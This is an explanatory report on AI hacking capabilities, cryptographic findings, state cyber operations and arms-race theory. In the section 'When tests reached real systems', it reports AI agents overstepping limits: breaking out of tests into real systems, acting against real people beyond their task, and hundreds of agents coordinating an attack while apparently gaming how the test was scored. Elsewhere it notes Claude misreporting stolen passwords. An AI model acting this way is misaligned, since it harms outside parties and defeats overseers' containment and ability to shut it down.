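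The Last Ones had no defenders, and AISI had planted a route for the models to find. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has no such route. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of those OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

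| Model | Solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The five hours in the title refers to the best run, which cost about $50. Twelve successes in a row are impressive but do not prove that the model never fails, since a model that failed 22% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of the same result.

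The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists important limits. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, so the test is better evidence of their ability to move through a network than of their ability to get in from outside. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching, and it was smaller than most company networks. AISI still calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models can probably do more than this one range requires.

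Zero Energy had no security team, so it did not test whether a model could stay hidden. This matters most for military use, where an operation may need to go undetected for years, as Stuxnet did.

### Tests by and for the companies

The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, where it had to find flaws that nobody had planted. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol:

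| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models failed at the top level of difficulty. They did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, which suggests that different things are difficult for people and for models.

OpenAI rates both of its GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. One criterion for this rating is that a model, given only a general goal, can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-protected target. AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support the rating.

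The public version of Astra has safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, in the company's own tests of attempts to get round them, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI chose the requests, and a determined attacker may think of others.

Anthropic tested whether agents find more flaws when they work together by having them search 15 open-source projects. Agents working separately found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, while agents that coordinated and shared information found 266 using 27 million, about a third as many tokens per flaw. Johnson (2026), in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, doubts that many people could afford this. But one attempt at an AISI range, which can use up to 100 million tokens, costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. Even at several times that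 price per token, getting access to the best models looks like a bigger obstacle than paying for them.

### Cheaper models and open weights

A cheap model can make up for some of its weakness by making more attempts. Johnson describes tests by XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, in which mid-priced models had become worth using for hacking tasks. Six months earlier, such models tended to lose track of what they were doing on long tasks.

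The price differences are large. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a full-length range run at $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another, DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro 71 times for the price of one run with Opus 4.6. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is:

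*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 71 attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent. If the model always gets stuck at the same step, its chance of success is zero and repetition is useless. On The Last Ones, V4-Pro did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older. Dozens of failed attempts on a real network would also give its owners more chances to notice.

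By December 2026 AISI had evidence that open-weight models were keeping up with the jump in hacking ability Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in the spring. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that on three new ranges, Moonshot AI's model, whose weights came out in November, matched the one Anthropic had released in June. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. The gap of about five months between the two releases is within the four to seven months AISI had measured earlier. If the gap holds, anyone will be able to download a model that matches GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability by about the middle of 2027.

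### Weaknesses in encryption

Many computers use cryptography to check that a message or a software update is genuine. RSA, one of the oldest widely used methods, relies on the difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers from their product, even though multiplying them is easy. Anyone can find that 3,233 is 53 × 61, but the product in a 1024-bit RSA key has about 309 digits. Whoever recovers its two factors can forge the owner's signature.

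In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with human cryptographers, had made two attacks on 1024-bit RSA keys cheaper. One attack forges signatures and the other factors keys, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026). Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. American standards stopped allowing 1024-bit keys for new signatures more than a decade ago, so the danger is mainly to old equipment that nobody has updated. A forged signature could make a malicious update for such equipment look genuine.

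In July, Mythos Preview had found a weakness in HAWK, a much newer method that was a candidate for a standard meant to resist future quantum computers. Experts had studied HAWK for two years. Birch (2026) reports in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that the model worked largely alone for about 60 hours, at a cost of around $100,000. For the smallest test version of HAWK, it cut the work of recovering a secret key from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the method from the competition for the standard. The discovery prevented harm because it came before anyone relied on HAWK.

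Later findings affect cryptographic methods already in use. *Feds: AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) describes a joint statement on 2 December in which American agencies said several AI companies had disclosed such findings. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency told operators of classified and military networks to replace their encryption faster. Unpublished work by OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the warnings, according to *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That work is separate from four papers that Anthropic published on 30 November, which the company says pose no practical threat to today's systems. Outsiders cannot judge how serious the unpublished findings are until the companies release them.

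### Spies and soldiers with AI agents

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its Claude model to carry out most of an espionage campaign. The company was highly confident that the hackers worked for the Chinese state. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases.

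Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at a few important decisions. If AI does a share *s* of the work, the same staff can run more operations by a factor of up to:

*1 / (1 − s)*

If AI does 80% of the work, the same number of people can run five times as many operations, and at 90% they can run ten times as many. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work or presented public information as secret, so people had to check its work. Some security researchers also complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for others to confirm its account.

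Anthropic could ban the hackers' accounts. If the hackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines, AI companies might not have known about the campaign.

Evidence on later state-linked cases is thinner. In February 2026 Google's threat researchers described hackers linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia using its Gemini model to do research and prepare attacks, but the researchers had seen no breakthrough that changed the overall threat. By July, DiMolfetta (2026) had reported in *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack* that researchers had found AI identifying flaws, generating commands and carrying out parts of intrusions. Attackers can use AI at every stage without leaving the whole campaign to it.

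The US Army is developing its own AI agents. In April 2026, Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the Army's networks and conducts cyberattacks, set up a team of about a dozen people called Task Force Lexington. According to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026), the team began with agents for a few jobs, such as data engineer and exploitation analyst. By October it had planned an entire Cyber Protection Team made up of agents.

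The agents first train on an isolated network. People check their work and retrain them, then gradually let them operate on the Army's part of the Pentagon network. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said that none had yet strayed and that the Army treats each one like a human beginner. He also described reducing the restrictions over time. Armies give people responsibility in the same way, but an agent's good record on simple tasks may not predict its behavior on harder ones. Eubank gave no figures on how well the agents perform.

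### When tests reached real systems

During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta entered real computer systems outside the tests. Martin (2026) notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most of them got in by basic means. The incidents are therefore better evidence of how well the developers contained their models than of the models' skill.

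AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes another incident, in which agents in one of the institute's tests took sustained action against real people, beyond what their task called for. The institute paused its riskiest tests. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding monitoring during tests and reconsidering how it designs them.

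These incidents cast doubt on three of the four conditions for stopping a machine. People did not always notice in time, and AISI added live monitoring only afterwards.

The condition that an order must take effect was only partly met. A developer can shut down a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but this does not undo what the model has already done elsewhere. In one of Anthropic's cases, a model had uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and shutting down the model would not have removed it.

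The OpenAI case is the most troubling for the condition that a machine must not resist shutdown or copy itself. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another, and that about 700 joined an attack on an outside company. Stopping one agent would have left hundreds running. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, so they were not rebelling against shutdown, but their actions still made them harder to control.

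Only the condition that the owners can accept the loss was easily met, since a developer can end a test run and start another. That condition would be harder to meet for an agent defending a military network during an attack.

### Who gains from AI, attackers or defenders

*Implications of AI for Cybersecurity*, a consultation the National Academies published in June 2026, predicts that AI will favour attackers in the near term and possibly defenders in the long term. An attacker can use AI to find a flaw, develop an exploit and write a deceptive message in less time and with less expertise. Defenders also have to check alarms, coordinate teams and install patches without breaking anything, and AI shortens that work less.

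Defenders can see all of their own systems, which gives them a long-run advantage that attackers find hard to copy. AI could check those systems continuously, repair flaws as they appear and respond to intrusions immediately. Today many organisations do these things separately and only occasionally.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) draws on earlier work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who argued that extra investment on both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. A simplified model shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, attackers find a share *p* of them and defenders independently find a share *q*. If a share *r* of the repairs reaches users in time, the number of flaws attackers can use is:

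*N × p × (1 − q × r)*

If software has 100 flaws, attackers and defenders have equally good tools for finding them, and users install every repair at once, the attackers' advantage depends on how many flaws each side finds. If each side finds 10%, attackers can use nine flaws. If each finds half, they can use 25. If each finds 99%, they can use only one, because defenders have also found almost all of them. Better AI therefore helps attackers until both sides find about half the flaws, and helps defenders after that.

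Late patches change this result. If both sides find 99% of the flaws but only half the repairs reach users in time, attackers can use 50 flaws, twice as many as at the earlier peak. In this model, better AI never makes a hospital that cannot update its equipment safer.

Much of the long-run outcome therefore depends on how quickly people install fixes and who has a reason to pay for them. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, makes a similar point, citing security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical, while defenders' are political. The National Academies compare the present with the early internet, when companies connected computers much faster than they secured them. Regulation, insurance and professional standards improved security only after serious incidents.

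So far there is clearer evidence that developers are fixing software flaws faster than that attackers are exploiting more of them. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that developers patched more than a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel in one month, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Attackers may lack access to the best models, or may already have known of more flaws than they could use. They may also be exploiting new flaws undetected, since spies have no reason to reveal their successes. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, still expects a sharp rise in attacks within months, mostly from old weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for too long.

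## Why rivals respond to each other's cyber-weapons

A government that expects more cyberattacks can secure its own computers. It can also break into a rival's computers to learn what the rival is planning, but the rival may mistake this for the start of an attack. Both may then spend more on hacking and on the AI that helps with it, even if neither wants a conflict.

Rivals that respond to each other's cyber-weapons face a security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but that fleet could also cut off Germany's trade and colonies, so Germany had reason to worry about it whatever Britain intended.

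### Jervis's two questions

Jervis, an American political scientist, argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends largely on whether attack has the advantage over defence and whether states can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defence.

The answer to the first affects how arms races develop. Suppose each side needs *k* dollars to offset every extra dollar the other spends. If one side adds $100 million and the two keep responding to each other, the total they add, in millions of dollars, is:

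*100 + 100k + 100k² + 100k³ + …*

If defence is cheap and *k* is 0.5, an initial $100 million leads to responses of $50 million, $25 million and $12.5 million, and total spending never exceeds $200 million. If attack is cheap and *k* is 1.2, the responses grow to $120 million, $144 million and $173 million, and the race continues until one side gives up or runs out of money. An advantage for attack also makes wars more likely to start, because a state that expects war has more reason to strike first.

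Jervis illustrated the second question with nuclear missiles. Missiles on submarines could destroy cities in retaliation but were little use against the other side's submarines, so each side could build more without weakening the other's ability to retaliate. Land-based missiles could be used either to retaliate or to destroy the other side's missiles on the ground, so nobody could tell from the missiles alone which use their owner intended.

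The two questions together give four possible situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **States cannot tell attack from defence** | Doubly dangerous | A dilemma, but states may still find ways to be safe together |
| **States can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible | Doubly stable |

Jervis thought Europe before 1914 came close to the most dangerous situation, largely because its leaders believed attack had the advantage. But the weapons of the time favoured defence, and he argued that if the leaders had understood this, no state would have had a reason to strike first. Governments' beliefs about cyber-weapons may therefore matter as much as the weapons' capabilities.

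For now, cyber-weapons seem to belong in the most dangerous category. Attackers probably have a near-term advantage over organisations that install patches slowly, and a program that can copy a ministry's files can often delete them too.

But Jervis thought the dilemma depends most on how much a state would lose if a rival took advantage of it. A state that can survive a surprise attack can wait to see what its rivals do. Iran recovered from two attacks on its petrol stations, and Ukraine recovered from the loss of its satellite modems. Cyber-weapons of this kind give states good reason to be suspicious of each other, but much less reason to start a war. That would change if a cyberattack could disable a country's nuclear forces.

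### Breaking in for defence

*The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, Buchanan's 2017 book, explains that attack and defence are especially hard to tell apart inside a computer network. A state can keep a missile at home until it needs it, but to be able to disable a particular network in wartime, it usually has to break in during peacetime. Its hackers have to study the system and adapt their code to it, sometimes testing the code on a replica. They have to do this even if the government wants the weapon only as a deterrent.

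States also break into rivals' computers to protect themselves. Using documents leaked by the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden, Buchanan describes how the US National Security Agency (NSA) responded to a group of Chinese hackers. It traced them through the machines they were using and broke into five of the computers from which they launched their operations. There it found their new tools and information about future targets, including biographies of senior White House officials. The NSA could use what it learned to block attacks before they reached American networks.

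If the Chinese had discovered the NSA on those computers, they could not have been sure it was there only for defence, because the same access might have let it wipe the machines. Buchanan expects officials in this position to consider how much they trust the intruder, how important the network is, and how dangerous they think intrusions are in general. A government could reasonably conclude that an attack is coming and decide to act first.

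Defense One (2017) applied the argument to implants, hidden programs that the United States could place in Russian networks. Even if one president wanted them only for defence, a later one could use them to attack, so Russia would have reason to respond.

Buchanan accepts that all states spy and that they all know it, which probably explains why they tolerate so many intrusions. None of the cases he describes led to war. His argument is strongest for networks such as power grids and military command systems, where there may be few secrets worth stealing and an attack could do severe damage.

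AI could make an intruder's purpose harder to judge. An AI agent might copy files one day and delete them the next without new code from its operators. But AI can also help a government find flaws in widely used software and publish the repairs. Nobody could mistake this kind of defence for an attack, because it makes rivals safer too, although the government could have kept the flaws secret for its own hackers to use.

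### When to use an exploit

A state that holds a working exploit has to decide whether to use it now or save it for something more important. The victim may find and repair the flaw after an attack, but someone else may find it first if the state waits.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modelled this choice. Each year, the stakes are like the roll of a die, from 1 for a minor dispute to 6 for a war. The state knows this year's stakes but not next year's, so it sets a threshold and uses the exploit whenever the stakes are at least that high. The value of the exploit to the state is:

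*V = pG / (1 − w(pS + (1 − p)P))*

Here *p* is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, and *G* is the average gain when they do. *S* is the chance that the exploit still works a year later if the state uses it, and *P* is the chance if the state saves it. The discount *w* makes a gain next year worth less than the same gain now.

Suppose *P* and *w* are both 0.9, and using the exploit halves its chance of surviving, so *S* is 0.45. With a threshold of 3, the state uses the exploit on four of the six rolls, so *p* is 2/3 and *G*, the average of 3, 4, 5 and 6, is 4.5. The exploit is then worth 3 ÷ 0.46, or about 6.5.

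Axelrod and Iliev calculated the value for other thresholds and other values of *P*, with *S* always half of *P*. The best result in each column is in bold:

| Use the exploit if the stakes are at least | *P* = 0.3 | *P* = 0.6 | *P* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **4.05** | 4.79 | 5.88 |
| 2 | 3.96 | **4.87** | 6.32 |
| 3 | 3.66 | 4.69 | **6.52** |
| 4 | 3.13 | 4.20 | 6.37 |
| 5 | 2.37 | 3.33 | 5.64 |
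| 6 | 1.33 | 1.98 | 3.88 |

A state should not use an exploit in minor disputes if the exploit will probably last. If it will probably be useless within a year, the state should use it at once, even when little is at stake.

The pattern is similar if wars matter far more than ordinary disputes. If the six possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, a state with a *P* of 0.9 should wait for stakes of at least 16, while one with a *P* of 0.3 should wait only for stakes of at least 2.

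Faster discovery of flaws lowers *P*, the chance that an unused flaw will still be usable a year later. Axelrod and Iliev cite research that found a rediscovery rate of only 3 to 5% within three years for flaws in two popular web browsers, which would put *P* close to 1. But *P* falls as more teams search. If each team independently has a 2% chance a year of finding a particular flaw and getting it repaired, *P* is 0.98⁵, or about 0.9, with five teams and about 0.3 with 60. AI makes it much cheaper to add searchers, and two governments that use the same AI model may well find the same flaws, which would lower *P* further.

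AI could also help an attacker replace an exploit soon after losing it. This would have much the same effect as raising *S*, so it too favours early use. When *P* is 0.8, raising *S* from 0.1 to 0.7 lowers the best threshold from 3 to 1.

This does not necessarily mean more attacks. In the table, an exploit is worth about a third less when *P* is 0.3 than when it is 0.9, and a state may have fewer exploits if defenders repair flaws quickly. The model also has only one attacker, whose target never retaliates. Axelrod and Iliev write that a fuller version would let each side attack the other.

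Axelrod and Iliev write that soon after Stuxnet was discovered, Iran attacked the oil company Saudi Aramco with a program that spread to 30,000 of its workstations. Mistakes in the code suggested that its makers had hurried, and Aramco finished cleaning up within four days. Axelrod and Iliev think Iran's leaders wanted to show people at home and abroad that they were not passive. That motive makes the stakes high, which fits their model, but the case is weak evidence for the model because they judged the stakes after they knew what Iran had done.

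They also warn defenders against judging their own weaknesses by quiet years, since an attacker with a good exploit may be saving it for a crisis. A government that takes this advice will keep preparing even if its rival appears inactive, and the rival may notice the preparations.

### Racing for a decisive advantage

The dilemma becomes much worse if the loser cannot recover. Some people expect this to happen with superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. They think it would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as a lead large enough to achieve "complete world domination".

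*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning behind these responses. In this account, once AI can do most AI research itself, the leader's systems improve faster than anyone else's, so its lead keeps growing. The leader then uses those systems to develop new weapons, such as cyberattacks that disable a rival's nuclear forces or defences that can stop its missiles. Eventually it can disarm its rival at little risk to itself.

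A lead matters more when progress is faster. AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a five-month lead means the leader's models can complete tasks about twice as long as its rivals' models can. If the length doubled every month, the same lead would mean tasks 32 times as long.

Even a large lead in AI might not be decisive. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that a decisive leap in military power would have to be extremely fast, because otherwise rivals would catch up or intervene. It would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, since a country years ahead in AI still cannot safely attack one that can destroy its cities.

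Leads in AI have also been short. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and argues that giving up safety rules permanently for an advantage that lasts months makes no sense. This is good evidence about ordinary progress, but past gaps cannot settle whether a decisive advantage is possible, because those who expect one are predicting a break from ordinary progress.

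The belief that the winner takes everything can be dangerous even if it is wrong. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, shows why with a model in which several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest score for ability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster for everyone.

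The teams' choices depend on their enmity, *e*. At 0, a team is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own. At 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. If there are two teams and both know that the leader is ahead by *Δ*, the leader chooses a safety level of:

*s = Δ / e*, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If the leader were any more careful, the other team would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking. If enmity falls to 0.4, the chance of disaster falls to 50%, and at an enmity of 0.2, the leader can be completely safe.

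More teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger. More surprisingly, so can knowing how capable the other teams are, because a team that can see that a rival is close knows exactly how much safety it has to give up. This weakens the case for openness as a way to calm a race, although openness about safety measures might have a different effect from openness about ability.

In the model, greater safety always means slower development. Abiri disputes this assumption, arguing that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty. This argument is more plausible for routine testing than for a decision to pause training for several months.

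### Deterrence by sabotage

A government that believed a rival was about to win such a race might try to stop that rival. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes basing deterrence on this threat. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is a proposed form of deterrence named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and because every state knows this, none would try. Rivals would act because the project might succeed and leave them at its owner's mercy, or because its owner might lose control of the AI and endanger everyone.

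Sabotage could start with covert cyberattacks that spoil a model's training and end with missile strikes on data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 paper, adds further steps, such as poisoning a model or destroying the factories that supply its chips. To keep the threat of sabotage from causing a war, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

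In simplified terms, a state gains from sabotage if:

*q × s × L > C*

Here *q* is the chance that the rival's project, if left alone, would lead to disaster for the state, *s* is the chance that sabotage prevents this, *L* is the loss from the disaster, and *C* is the cost of sabotage, including the risk of retaliation. If *q* is 20% and *s* is 50%, sabotage is worthwhile only if the loss is more than ten times the cost. A cyberattack costs little, but developers keep copies of their models and can often restart from one. Bombing a data centre would do more lasting damage but carry a much higher risk of war.

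Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers already deter each other in this way. They argue reasonably that a giant project would be hard to hide and easy to attack. They also note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But it did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964, so the example also shows how reluctant a strong state can be to carry out such an attack.

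Clancy and Naugle (2026) note in *AI Sovereignty* that Iran has already targeted data centres with drones. They model two states that can each build up their own supplies of chips, electricity, water and skilled workers or damage the other's. The drone attacks show that data centres can be targets, but not that the threat of attack would make a government give up an AI project.

Cyber-weapons make a poor deterrent partly because a state that reveals an exploit lets its rival repair the flaw, whereas a nuclear power can display its missiles without making them useless. If the state keeps the exploit secret, the rival may not believe the threat. The state would also have to break into the rival's AI companies in advance and keep finding new ways in. Buchanan expects rivals to mistake this behaviour for preparation for an attack. As exploits expire faster, the state has more reason to sabotage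 a project before it knows whether the project is dangerous.

It may also be hard to tell which projects justify sabotage. Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from general improvements, not special training, so a rival watching the data centre by satellite could not have told that the model would have this ability. This casts doubt on Katzke and Futerman's argument that a project to build superintelligence would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI.

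### Whether states have to race

Supporters of racing often reason as if states were in a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out this view with a table of payoffs before arguing against it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the best humans at every mental task.) The middle column below has their numbers, and the last has invented numbers for the alternative that Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma:

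| What the state and its rival do | Payoff to the state in a prisoner's dilemma | Payoff to the state in a trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| The state races alone | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| The rival races alone | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing leaves a state better off whatever its rival does, so both states race and each gets a payoff of 2, when each could have had 3 if both had held back. In the trust dilemma, racing is better only if the rival races too, so with these payoffs a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least an even chance that its rival will do the same.

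Katzke and Futerman think that racing alone is worse than mutual restraint because a country that races alone faces several dangers. Its rivals may attack before it finishes. It may lose control of the AI, which is assumed to be powerful enough to defeat any army. If it keeps control, the few people in charge of the AI may become too powerful for a democracy to restrain. Anyone who wants to race because superintelligence would be overwhelmingly powerful has to take these dangers seriously.

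However, leaders may not see the payoffs this way. A government that is confident in its engineers, or terrified of its rival, might still prefer to race alone. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials could accept a more than 10% risk of losing control rather than fall behind. By contrast, they say, the physicist Arthur Compton set a limit of three in a million for the risk that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

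"Arms race" may also be the wrong term. Abiri cites several scholars who reject it. One of them, Scharre, argued in 2021 that military competition in AI was not an arms race but could still lead armed forces to cut corners on testing. Companies pay for most AI development and compete for customers, which has little to do with matching a rival's weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a race needs a finish line. Countries compete over economic growth, but none can win that competition once and for all, and AI may be similar.

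The Pentagon's budget requests for 2027 make the military part of the competition harder to dismiss than it was in 2021. Calling the competition a race also affects policy, whether or not the label is accurate. If each government loosens its safety rules because it believes the other is racing, both end up less safe. Abiri calls this "mutually assured deregulation".

*From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), from China's Fudan University, discusses the memorandum that President Trump signed in June. It predicts that if one country speeds up its military use of AI, others will adjust and try to catch up. It also warns that commanders who trust AI too much could mistake a local incident for a deliberate signal, and that states have no well-established channels for explaining AI accidents to each other. The paper focuses on American policy and does not examine China's own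 military AI, but its account of how rivals respond would apply equally to both countries.

Rivals have cooperated over cyber operations before. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use a direct line between their governments for cyber incidents, and in 2016 President Obama used it to warn Russia about interference in the American election. In 2015 Obama and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online to help its companies. Security firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a time, though the decline had started before the agreement. American officials later accused China of breaking the agreement, and neither it nor the one with Russia stopped ordinary spying.

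Nuclear treaties went further because inspectors could check compliance. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), a 1987 treaty banned one Soviet missile that looked the same from outside as another it allowed. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI model is dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz therefore suggest starting with confidence-building measures, in which states share information about their military AI without agreeing to limit it.

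## Do cyber-weapons shorten the timeline for AI?

A state that fears its rivals' cyber-weapons has a reason to want better AI. The claim that cyber-weapons therefore shorten the timeline for AI depends on four premises:

1. AI models get better at hacking as they get better at programming, so nobody needs a weapons programme to gain the ability.
2. Software needs no factory, so little time passes between having the ability and using it.
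3. States that see the ability fear that rivals will use it.
4. This fear makes them speed up AI.

All four must hold for cyber-weapons to shorten the development timeline. The second and third could shorten decision time by themselves, even if nobody is building AI any faster.

### Hacking as a by-product of programming

To break into a program, a hacker reads its code, looks for cases its author overlooked, then writes and tests more code. Programmers do much the same when they fix bugs, so a company that trains a model to program also teaches it most of what hacking requires.

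GPT-5.6 Sol is a general model that improved at programming, genetics and hacking at the same time. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the model was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of writing exploits while producing only about a third as much text. On another such test, the GPT-5.6 models did better when OpenAI let them reason for longer, which also helps with ordinary work.

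However, the skills don't advance evenly. GPT-5.6 Sol found bugs in the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself. A state might still have needed a weapons programme to close that gap. The gap did not last long, since OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 "Critical" for cybersecurity by December.

Companies also work on hacking deliberately. OpenAI, for example, released a model called GPT-5.5-Cyber in the spring. But general skill does not tell an attacker how a particular target works, so Stuxnet's makers had to learn how Natanz worked.

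The first premise is largely right, but it implies that hacking ability is mainly a result of faster AI development. Hacking ability can speed up that development only if people respond to it, for example by spending more on AI or stealing a model.

### From ability to use without a factory

Early drones could take years to go from a successful test to combat, as the US Navy's assault drones did. The American copies of the V-1 were never used in combat.

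Customers can use a finished AI model on the day its developer releases it. According to Anthropic, hundreds of millions of people were using its model Claude Fable 5 by June 2026.

Software still needs data centres full of chips, which take a long time to build. Operations against well-protected targets also need preparation, and even a finished model may not reach the people who need it. Anthropic, for example, chose not to give everyone access to its Mythos model at once. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that two months after announcing the model, Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations to the group with early access.

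In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. The response shows how much defenders' permission to use AI models matters. In *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, Ondrejka (2026) describes how the company's security team tried to investigate with American commercial models. The models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The team instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. This took hours instead of the usual days.

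Ondrejka, chief technology officer of a company that sells planning software to the armed forces, declares a commercial interest in easier access. But the case supports the argument that AI can give defenders more time only if they are allowed to use it.

The second premise therefore holds better for decision time than for the whole path from an idea to a weapon. A state that has the model, the computers and a way into the target can act very quickly.

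### Fear of what a rival might do

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said he was concerned that companies were releasing "cyber weapons" such as Mythos (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). Fudan University cites a Reuters report that the US Commerce Department worried that military and intelligence users in China and Russia would get hold of Anthropic's newest models.

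Officials may have had other motives. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military contracts when it restricted the company's models. While the Commerce Department was trying to keep Anthropic's newest models from foreigners, the NSA was reportedly still using Mythos Preview. The fear could still have been sincere, since states usually want the weapons they fear in a rival's hands.

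The kind of fear officials had matters more for the fourth premise. The obvious response to fearing that a rival will build a better model is to build faster, but if officials fear that the rival will use an American model, the obvious response is to keep that model away from the rival. The fears that officials voiced in June 2026 were mostly about American models.

### Executive Order 14409 and early access

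President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary process for the most capable models:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of hacking ability, and the NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
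3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can start securing critical infrastructure early.

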